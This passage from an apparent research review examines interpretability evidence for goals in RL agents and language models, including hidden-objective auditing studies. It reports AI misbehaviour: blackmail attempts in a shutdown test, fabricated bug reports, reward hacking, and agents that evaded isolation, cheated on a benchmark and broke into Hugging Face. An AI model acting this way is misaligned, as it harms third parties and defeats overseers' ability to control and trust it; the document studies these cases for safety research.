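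Mini and colleagues first tried to predict the mouse's choice in about 5,000 mazes where the two routes split at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A formula based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which should not matter to a mouse that compares routes, because it has to walk around the walls. Mini and colleagues infer that the sight of cheese nearby triggers cheese-seeking, which would make it more of an impulse than a plan. The evidence is thin, since the formula is still right 81.7% of the time without that distance.

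About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds roughly to the maze. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels whose positive values tracked the cheese's location. To test whether the network used these channels, they ran it on one maze and replaced the eleven channels' activations with those from a second maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The difference shows that the network uses the location of the cheese. But if the channels carried no other information, the 11% figure should have been close to zero.

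Then they edited the channels by hand. Setting a single activation in one of them, channel 55, to a high value often made the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the matching part of the maze. They scored each edit by the typical probability of a correct move along the shortest path to the chosen square,

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct move at step $i$. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average was 0.647 for edits to channel 55 and 0.695 for edits to all eleven channels. These figures sound better than they are. At 0.695 per step, a mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move less than 3% of the time, although it might still arrive after some detours. Squares far from the route to the top right corner were the hardest to steer it to. Putting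 real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

### A goal or a belief about where the cheese is

The eleven channels pass all three tests to some extent, but they encode the location of the cheese. Telling a hungry man that the bread is in the cellar changes his beliefs without changing his hunger. Similarly, the edits to channel 55 may have changed the network's representation of where the cheese is without changing the mouse's goal.

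Another experiment supports this reading. Mini and colleagues subtracted the network's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese, and called the difference a "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector from the network's activations, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese, and in several mazes it behaved exactly as if they had hidden the cheese. Subtracting the vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector did not make the mouse keener on cheese. If the vector stood for the desire for cheese, subtracting it should have worked wherever the cheese was, and adding it should have had some effect.

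The misgeneralized goal was the corner, which the cheese channels do not represent. The closest the study comes to representing it is a "top-right vector", the difference between the activations in a maze with a path to the extreme top right and those in the original maze. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. The experimenters could therefore increase the mouse's tendency to go to the corner without having found what normally produces it. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a later forum post, says the maze study traced misgeneralization to an internal feature that correlates imperfectly with the true goal. That overstates the result, because the eleven cheese channels track the true goal.

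The network tracks the cheese and acts on its location. Someone who had found these channels before seeing the mouse outside its training mazes would probably have predicted, wrongly, that it would go to the cheese wherever it was. Mini and colleagues already knew that the network misgeneralized, and had chosen it for that reason. They conclude that it pursues several goals depending on the context. Their behavioural results fit that description, but they found an internal state for only one of the goals.

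### Networks without a place for the goal

Researchers soon began adding vectors to the activations of language models too. Two later studies looked for something like the cheese channels in agents playing more complicated games, but did not find it.

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent that has to reach a gem. Locked doors may block the way, and the agent has to collect blue, green and red keys in that order to open them. The experimenter then tested the agent in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it went to the blue key first 93% of the time. This is goal misgeneralization by the behavioural definition, and it resembles the agent that collected more keys than it had chests to open.

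No channel in this network stood for a particular key, and the same channels responded to every object at different strengths. Probes on one layer identified the agent's current target with 99.3% accuracy, but one can already work out what the target should be from the keys still on the screen. The interventions are more informative. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent go to the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go to the red key first 52% of the time. This is impressive control for such a crude edit, but it falls short of the third test because the experimenter could not easily predict which number would lead to which key.

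A more targeted edit did produce the predicted result. In the unedited network, strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and they fade as it collects each object. When the experimenter set these activations to zero in three of the four arms, the agent always went to the fourth. It avoided the edited arms whichever objects they contained, so the activations seem to mark locations to visit rather than particular objects to collect. Of these studies, this one comes closest to finding the mechanism behind a misgeneralized goal. It shows how the agent keeps track of where it still has to go, but only partly explains why it goes for a useless key first.

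*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports a mostly negative result. The agent was a network with about 5 million parameters that played Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. Probes on the network's activations predicted its supposed goals accurately, but probes on the raw observations did just as well, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make the next step obvious. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

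Changing the weights worked better. The experimenter trained copies of the agent on single tasks, such as killing cows, then transplanted between 500 and 50,000 of the altered weights into the original. The original then did as well as the copy on the new task. But each transplant worked for only one task, and the experimenter found no common set of weights that could be adjusted to give the agent an arbitrary goal. The post concludes that the agent has "goal-conditioned reflexes" and no long-range reasoning that anyone could redirect. This is close to Carlsmith's messy picture of goal-directedness, in which a model has no separate component for its goal.

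### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish, and planning matters much more than in an ordinary maze. Several researchers have studied a kind of network called a DRC, which learns the game from reward alone, without a built-in model of the game. Before each move, it runs its three layers three times, and each pass through the layers is called a tick.

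In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans using three steps that closely match the tests for a goal. They first trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". The probes' only input was the 32 activations for that square in one layer, yet they did far better than probes trained on the raw board. When drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

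These routes formed over successive ticks, several at a time, growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the network began with a short route that turned out to be blocked and replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the decoded plans became better predictions of its later actions.

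They then changed the agent's plans. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box to a target. The agent normally took the short route. To redirect it, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar size.

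| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and some sets did much better than others. Part of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the short route. But that disturbance alone cannot explain success rates above 90%, or the large gap in the third layer when the edit concerned a box.

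In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that a network of the same kind stores its plan in a form that can be read without a probe. In some channels, which they call "path channels", a high value at a square means that a box there will move in the direction that channel represents. When they erased what 59 of these channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels they tested lowered it by 10.5%.

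They also edited the channels to change the agent's next move. Edits to the channels for box movements succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on probes. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. An earlier study by several of the same researchers, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), relied on such probes.

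Because the channels are readable, Taufeeque and colleagues could work out much of the planning method from the network's weights. Some weights copy a high value from one square to the next, which extends a route. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase it, so that another can form. Where two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. When the researchers multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level. Few other explanations of a network's behaviour have led to such a specific and successful change.

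### Whether the planner has an objective

The edits to the Sokoban networks changed the agent's route, but the agent still put boxes on targets. The edits are therefore very good evidence of a plan but only indirect evidence of a goal. A test of the goal would have to make the agent plan a route to a square that isn't a target and push a box there. The targets are also visible on the board, so the network may not need a separate record of its goal.

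Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have shown that mesa-optimizers exist. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer requires both search and an explicit objective. The Sokoban network clearly searches, since it builds routes, abandons bad ones and chooses between the rest. For the explicit objective, Taufeeque and colleagues point to the network's path channels, which work rather like scores. Targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the network chooses the route with the higher score.

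The training reward subtracts 0.1 for each step, so a longer route should have a lower score, but the path channels do not register length. The network usually picks the shorter route because it grows all its routes at the same speed and the shorter one tends to connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes. What the network pursues is therefore partly in its scores and partly in the timing of its search. It is doubtful that this amounts to an explicitly represented objective, though it should satisfy the looser account of Ngo and colleagues, who allow a network to hold outcomes and plans implicitly.

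Even when researchers find a planner inside a network, its plan may not decide what the network does. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examined the network behind Leela, a strong chess engine. In certain positions, the squares on which pieces would land in future moves had an unusually large influence on the network's choice of its next move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the analysis on puzzles that the network "forgets", to find out whether the look-ahead had failed or something else had overridden it. The paper reports that learned priors override the look-ahead.

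### Predicting the failure before the test

The difference between the Sokoban network's scores and its training reward is the best example of inspection revealing an unintended preference that good play had hidden, though the preference was harmless. In another case, with a much simpler agent, the experimenters inspected the agent before testing it and correctly predicted that it would fail. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that had to reach a goal square without touching lava. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent's policy was a decision tree, a set of branching rules that a person can read, and the rules suited only that layout. When the experimenters moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck. After they trained it on varied layouts, it solved them.

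The study presents this as a detection of goal misgeneralization, but by Langosco and colleagues' standard, getting stuck is a failure of capability. The method also replaces the network with something readable instead of finding the goal inside the network, which is the hard part of the problem.

Brown and Young predicted their maze agents' preferences from training history alone. For small agents that developers can train by the hundred, this is a better way to predict preferences than any that studies of activations have yet produced. It is much less useful to a developer who trains one very large system and has no similar systems to fit a predictive model to.

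Inspecting the network could in principle also have helped researchers anticipate the mouse's behavior. A researcher could have subtracted the cheese vector in mazes from training alone and watched whether the mouse still ran to the corner. But deleting the cheese from the picture would have revealed the same thing, with no knowledge of the network. Inspection is more useful when nobody can create the situation that would reveal the problem, but the right activations would also be harder to find then. Mini and colleagues found the cheese channels by moving the cheese and seeing which activations moved with it.

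## Looking for goals inside language models

If researchers write out a maze as text and state the goal in the prompt, they can search a language model much as they searched the mouse's network for the cheese channels. A goal the model acquired in training is much harder to find this way, because researchers need to know what the goal is to know what to move.

### A goal stated in the prompt

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on navigating grids made of text symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and the model's position. The model is prompted to reach the goal in as few steps as possible and chooses one move at a time. The grids range in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and in layout from open floors to mazes without loops.

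The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, whereas the corner-seeking mouse would have done badly on such a test.

The experimenters also put keys in some grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, the model still collected the now useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves were towards it. When two equally short routes led to the goal and only one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. The experimenters conjecture that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. If so, the model resembles the gem-seeking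 agent that kept going to a useless blue key. But the prompt for these grids included the rule that the model must pick up a key before it can open a door, so part of the attraction may come from the instructions.

To see what the network represents, the experimenters trained probes to reconstruct the grid from its activations. They used activations from the end of the prompt, where the tokens are formatting markers that are the same for every grid, so the network itself must have carried any information about the layout there. Given these activations and a square's coordinates, a probe predicted what the square contained. A probe with a hidden layer was right about 70% of the time. On 11-by-11 grids it was right 75.7% of the time, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The reconstructed grids showed walls poorly and often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, although the best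 single guess was on average less than two steps from the actual goal.

The gap between the two probes may be due more to the probes themselves than to how the network stores the layout. The paper takes it as a sign that the network stores the layout in a non-linear form. But a linear probe adds a score for the activations to a score for the coordinates, so a change in the activations alters its score for "goal" by the same amount in every square. To locate the goal, the effect of the activations has to depend on the square, which the larger probe can manage much more easily. A linear probe that predicted the goal's row and column directly would be a fairer comparison.

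With the recovered map, the experimenters could check whether the model's mistakes on the true grid were sensible given how it represented the grid. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the recovered map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid, 57.9% were optimal on the map. The experimenters infer that a substantial share of the mistakes came from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

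This is weaker than it sounds, because the true grid fitted the model's moves better than the map did at every size. On the largest grids, the true grid scored 78.7% and the map 78.5%. So for every mistake the map explains, it makes at least one correct move look like a mistake. The map scored higher than the true grid when several candidate positions were allowed for the model and the goal, but extra candidates also make it easier for any move to count as optimal.

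Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 66.5% of the time using activations from after the model's written reasoning, and 41.5% of the time using activations from before it. The earlier activations were better for predicting all of the first five moves correctly, which the probe did 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do this about 0.1% of the time. But real routes often continue in one direction, so a probe could beat random guessing without having found a plan.

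The causal evidence is the weakest part. The experimenters took pairs of grids that called for different moves and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the move, and copying all layers changed it only at the tokens that spell out the grid or at the token just before the answer. Neither success is surprising, because replacing every layer's activations for the grid comes close to showing the model the other grid, and replacing them just before the answer copies the other answer. The most informative edit would be to move only the goal on the recovered map and see whether the model heads for the new square, but the study does not include it.

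The experiments support the claim that the model is goal-directed in this task. It adjusts its route when the grid changes, fetches a key when it needs one, and keeps a rough record of its location and destination. But the prompt supplied the goal, and the probes recovered the location of a square marked "G", just as the cheese channels recovered the location of the cheese. These results don't test whether the model learned some other goal in training. The model's attraction to useless keys is the closest thing to such a goal in the study, but "key" was not one of the map probes' possible outputs.

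### Objectives planted in training

Researchers can test methods for finding learned goals by training an objective into a model and asking other people to discover it. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a language model that reward models, the networks that score answers during training, had certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They also trained it to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model without knowing its objective discovered it.

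This shows that auditors can find a concealed objective, but it is hard to tell from the count alone how much inspecting the network helped. Human auditors use many methods at once, and they cannot repeat the audit with fewer tools after they learn the answer. In a different auditing game, Taylor and colleagues (2025) found that access to a model's outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

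Researchers can restart an AI auditor from scratch as often as they like, so Sheshadri and colleagues used one to compare tools. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model, used any extra tool it had, and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if at least one was right.

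| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Letting the model continue raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Dictating the start of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Shifting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools in the table need no access to activations. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by between three and four percentage points. Shifting activations towards honesty did particularly badly because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor followed these false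 leads.

Some of the failures came from the auditor rather than its tools. One tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into features that people can label. When the auditor used it on a model that faked solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests, the tool picked out features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. With another model, the same tool pointed to AI regulation and raised the auditor's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16, although the auditor succeeded in 15 with two of the prompting tools. A better auditor might therefore get more out of the activations.

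The prompting tools seem to work partly by making a model reproduce its training material. Continuing raw text worked best on models that had learned from documents. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The auditor discovered this by making the model write users' messages, in which it invented users who said they worked there. This approach can succeed when the training data contain the unwanted behaviour. In goal misgeneralization, the training feedback is correct, so recovering it would give an auditor only the equivalent of the original CoinRun levels, which are consistent with both goals.

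Many of the planted behaviours are also not goals in any strict sense. One model grows increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, and another always flatters the user. A third is described as secretly wanting users to become attached to it, but an auditor can succeed by describing how it steers conversations, without showing that it wants anything. The success rates also do not measure how often the auditor would accuse a model that had nothing planted in it, which a developer would need to know before acting on an accusation.

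### Words that a model does not say

An auditor usually has no labelled examples for training a probe. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoid this problem by looking for whatever a model is disposed to talk about. For each layer $\ell$, they measure how a small change in the activations $h_\ell$ at position $t$ in a text would shift the final layer's activations at the same position or a later one, $t'$. They then average over positions and a thousand texts:

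$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

The method multiplies an activation by this matrix and treats the result as if it came from the final layer, which gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The top tokens are the ones the activation would make the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average over many contexts. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a matrix of derivatives. Its output is a ranked list of words, many of which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

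Edits to the model's internal representations suggest that it uses at least some of what the lens shows. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in these representations while the model was reading a Spanish passage. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for the word for "hello", it gave "Bonjour". But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish.

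A model's routine behaviour can therefore depend on something other than the state it reports from. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour might also bypass the lens if training had reinforced it enough to make it automatic, and they do not claim that monitoring with the lens is sufficient. This is a serious limitation for goal misgeneralization like CoinRun's, because running right is a very well-practised behaviour. A deceptive model that has to work out in each new situation whether to behave well seems more likely to leave a trace, so the lens may be best suited to claims that assume a lot of goal-directedness.

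Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. They checked whether "reward" or "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens as the model began its answers. Both words appeared consistently, even for unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither appeared in a comparison model without the planted objective. The logit lens, an older method that doesn't correct for how activations change between layers, found neither word in the model with the objective.

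The experimenters knew which two words to look for. An auditor working blind would have seen them in a list with "AI", "chat", "assistant" and "prompt", and might not have followed them up. The words also identify a subject but not the model's goal. A model that had learned about biased reward models and had the goal of not exploiting the biases might produce the same list. Comparing the model with the planted goal to one that knew the same facts but had not learned to exploit the biases would help distinguish knowledge from a goal.

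A second case involves a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained in stages. It first learned from documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks. Reinforcement learning on real coding tasks then taught it to cheat, and it began to misbehave in other ways it had not been trained to. Finally, safety training removed some of the misbehaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model from each stage 40 ordinary coding prompts. When they made the answer start with "I", words like "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were common at every stage after the document training, but almost absent in a model that had not been trained on those documents.

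Gurnee and colleagues interpret the words as a representation of deceptive intent. But the words appeared before reinforcement learning had taught the model to cheat in practice, so they may partly reflect the documents' subject matter. The later changes fit the interpretation better, since reinforcement learning made the words more frequent and safety training made them less frequent again. This case is also closer to goal misgeneralization than most planted behaviours are, because some of the misbehaviour arose without direct training.

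### From words to beliefs and goals

The word "fake" appeared in several of these audits, and its meaning seems to vary between them. When Claude Opus 4.5 read invented search results, "fake" appeared along with "injection" and "fraud", which fits a judgement that someone had planted the results. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a staged story that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, "fake" appeared again, which fits a suspicion that the story was a test. When Claude Opus 4.6 had failed to find a bug in some code and decided to invent one, "fake" appeared on the word "add", where it seems to reflect an intention to deceive.

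Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes because each is an attitude towards a proposition. Someone can believe that the coin is at the end of the level or want it to be there, and the proposition is the same. The stated framework for the grid-world study is David Chalmers's proposal to interpret AI systems in terms of such attitudes. The study's probes recover something like beliefs about the grid. The Jacobian lens recovers words rather than whole propositions. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates these concepts. It also does not show whether the model believes something, fears it or intends to bring it about. An auditor has to infer that from the transcript or from what happens when the words' influence is removed.

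The blackmail story allows a test of the second kind. In it, an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. The experimenters then removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar tokens from its activations. After that, it mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. This supports reading "fake" here as a belief that the scenario was not real, since removing it changed the model's behaviour as losing such a belief should.

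The result is less informative about goals. In the 13 runs, the model treated the shutdown as a real threat and tried to prevent it with blackmail, which fits a goal of self-preservation. But it declined in the other 167, usually for ethical reasons, so any such goal was weak or outweighed by others. The edit may also have disturbed other parts of the model's reasoning. Neel Nanda, who leads a language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and contributed to the external commentary, warns that the lens's word directions are noisy. He expects deleting them removes only part of a concept, and that interventions magnify the errors.

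Another of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments comes closer to detecting a preference. They gave Sonnet 4.5 choices with no obviously correct answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. Then they started its answer with the option it had rejected. Immediately afterwards, "BUT" rose strongly in the lens. It was much weaker when they started the answer with the preferred option or with a factual error, although other words of disagreement appeared after the error. The rise in "BUT" therefore seems specific to the model's own preferences, and not just a response to text it would not have written.

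Mazeika and colleagues forced models to choose between options, which left open whether the models had real preferences. The "BUT" is some evidence that the choice leaves a trace beyond the answer. That trace had little influence on what the model did next, though, since in 88% of cases the model argued for the option it had rejected.

The clearest evidence that such states guide behaviour comes from a training experiment. Gurnee and colleagues took unfinished transcripts of Claude Haiku 4.5 at work, added a question asking it to reflect on its principles, and trained it to give a thoughtful answer. They trained it only on the reflections, not on the work. They then put the model in situations where an agent had failed to find a software bug and fabricated one, and asked for a progress report without asking the model to reflect. The average dishonesty score, on a scale where 1 means presenting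 the fabrication as real, fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training.

After training, words like "ethical" and "honestly" were more prominent in the lens before the model began to answer. Removing the directions for 176 such tokens raised the trained model's score to 0.22 and left the untrained model's at 0.25, so these directions accounted for most of the improvement. The evidence was less clear on a second test, in which the prompt contained a hidden instruction to mislead the user. Removing ethics-related directions raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but also raised the untrained model's from 0.38 to 0.48.

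Here the experimenters changed an internal state and got the change in behaviour they expected, which is more than the grid-world study achieved. This result still does not settle whether honesty is a goal for the model or a consideration that, when active, affects the next few sentences. A model with a goal of honesty should also take unfamiliar steps to correct a false impression, even when doing so interferes with its task. The two tests do not check for this, because they measure only what the model says when someone asks.

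### More than one explanation

An activation can have several descriptions in terms of the lens's words. The vocabulary contains more tokens than the activations have dimensions, so, as Gurnee and colleagues note, there is no unique way to break an activation down into word directions. A small invented example shows the problem. Suppose that activations have two dimensions, and that the directions are $(1, 0)$ for "reward", $(0, 1)$ for "rater" and $(1, 1)$ for "approval". Then the activation $(2, 1)$ has at least two descriptions:

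$$(2, 1) = 2 \times \text{reward} + 1 \times \text{rater} = 1 \times \text{reward} + 1 \times \text{approval}.$$

Gurnee and colleagues consider only combinations of a few directions with no negative amounts. Both of these combinations qualify because each uses positive amounts of two directions. In a real network, most combinations will fit an activation badly and a researcher can ignore them, but finding one that fits well does not rule out another.

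Nanda does not consider the lens canonical, and mentions probes and sparse autoencoders as other ways to get the same information. He reproduced the paper's core claims on a different model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and expects the lens to be useful to auditors mainly as a source of hypotheses. He also expects it to miss important things and raise many false alarms. He describes the lens as finding variables, not algorithms, meaning that it can show that a network has stored a concept but reveals little about how the network computed it. Supporting a claim about a goal usually requires knowing part of the algorithm too, because whether a stored concept is a goal depends on how the network uses it to choose actions.

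Interventions reduce the ambiguity about what an internal state represents, but they do not remove it. Suppose researchers find a state in an assistant that becomes stronger whenever an answer is helpful, and strengthening it makes the assistant more helpful. The state might represent what helps the user or what a rater would approve of. If the helpful answers were also the approved ones throughout training, both interpretations fit the measurements and the result of the intervention. Rajcic and Søgaard's question about how finely to describe a goal therefore also applies to states inside a network.

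To tell the two labels apart, researchers need cases in which the helpful answer and the approved answer differ. Behavioural tests need such cases too, but inspection doesn't require the model to act in them. The model can read a description of a rater who rewards flattery while researchers record whether the state follows the user's interests or the rater's approval. That would be useful where the real situation is too dangerous to stage, although a model might represent a situation differently when it only reads about it.

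Most of the evidence that these methods can find a goal comes from models in which researchers planted something, and planted goals may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations. A goal that developed gradually throughout training might be much more spread out. Even among planted behaviours, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest. Because success depends so much on how a behaviour was planted, results with planted goals are a poor basis for estimating success with goals that nobody planted.

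In a closer test, training would determine the goal. Researchers could build an assistant like Shah and colleagues' scheduling assistant, with correct rewards but only training cases in which Alice wants to meet in restaurants. They could train many copies with different random seeds, which might not all learn the same goal. Before anyone tested the copies, auditors would inspect each one and say which goal it had learned. There would be no documents about a hidden objective for them to recover. The researchers would then check the auditors' answers by having Alice ask each copy for a video call for the first time.

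## What observation of frontier systems can show

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had planted an objective in these agents for auditors to find, and people outside OpenAI could not see the rewards used to train them. Claims about the goals of frontier systems usually begin with an incident like this one or with a staged test. Someone examines what the system did and wrote, then proposes a goal that would explain the behavior. A flawed reward, ambiguous instructions or errors that serve no common goal might also explain it.

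### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. The instructions allowed the agents to use only the specified weakness, but some tasks seem impossible that way. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

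*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs what happened next. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to cheat on the test. About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, using login credentials they had found online and flaws in the company's systems to reach private data. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

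Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI concluded in August that the models had tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues judged that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the automated scorer worked. All three agree that the models were trying to pass, but disagree about what the models hoped to find at Hugging Face.

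The best evidence for METR's reading is that the agents kept looking for a way to fool a scorer when they could already produce the correct flag for any task. They had worked out how to do that within hours of setting up their message board, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained the flag in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the flags alone would have earned full marks. The goal of having the right answer and the goal of having a grader accept it normally lead to the same actions. Here the agents' mistaken belief made them lead to different actions, and the agents acted as if they had the second goal.

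The agents' stated reasons are less decisive. Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The tools labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts, so by these labels at least 86 wanted both. When the tools had to pick one main motive for each agent, they picked the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. But an agent might also want the records to learn how the scorer works, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail.

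If we know an agent's goal, we should also be able to predict when it will stop. A rat that represents water as its goal soon stops going to the place where the water used to be. One leading agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems might host the programs it was supposed to attack, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection between them. This suggests that attacking Hugging Face was only a means to an end. But the agent's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget. Many other agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help and joined in the hope of finding something useful.

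Some of the agents' behaviour does not fit the goal of passing their own tests. Agents ran experiments that were likely to end their runs, because the results would help others. Several of them believed they had already disqualified themselves and so had little to lose. One of these still had a large budget left and hesitated before concluding, "Sacrifice rational." The agents may have had a goal of helping one another, or they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this explanation.

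Ambiguous instructions do not explain the attack well. The investigators found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of its task, and many agents wrote that it was not. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. The agents could therefore recognise limits and sometimes kept to them, but ethical concerns rarely stopped them.

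Random error does not fit well either. Of 533 agents active on the message board before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. But error-incoherence compares separate runs, and these agents were reading one another's messages, so a few persuasive ones could have moved hundreds. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents, and if there were 20,000, only about 6% ever used this board.

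Task difficulty helps explain which agents these were. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 198 that no model had solved. I calculate that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. Impossible tasks have the same effect as moving the coin in CoinRun. An agent with the goal of passing can do the work as intended on a solvable task, but on an impossible one it has to cheat or give up.

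### Whether the reward was correct

Even if the agents' goal was to get a grader to accept their work, this was goal misgeneralization only if the feedback in training was correct. That is hard to establish, because developers reward a frontier model on a vast number of tasks and rarely publish the rewards.

Here OpenAI's review suggests the reward was flawed. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to set the time on a social media post but had no proper way to do it. It gave itself full control of the computer it was using and changed the time that way. OpenAI says the model received a reward in cases like this one too. Both cheating and probing of this kind became more common in training that contributed to the model behind most of the attack.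 To the extent that such rewards explain the attack, it is a case of specification gaming.

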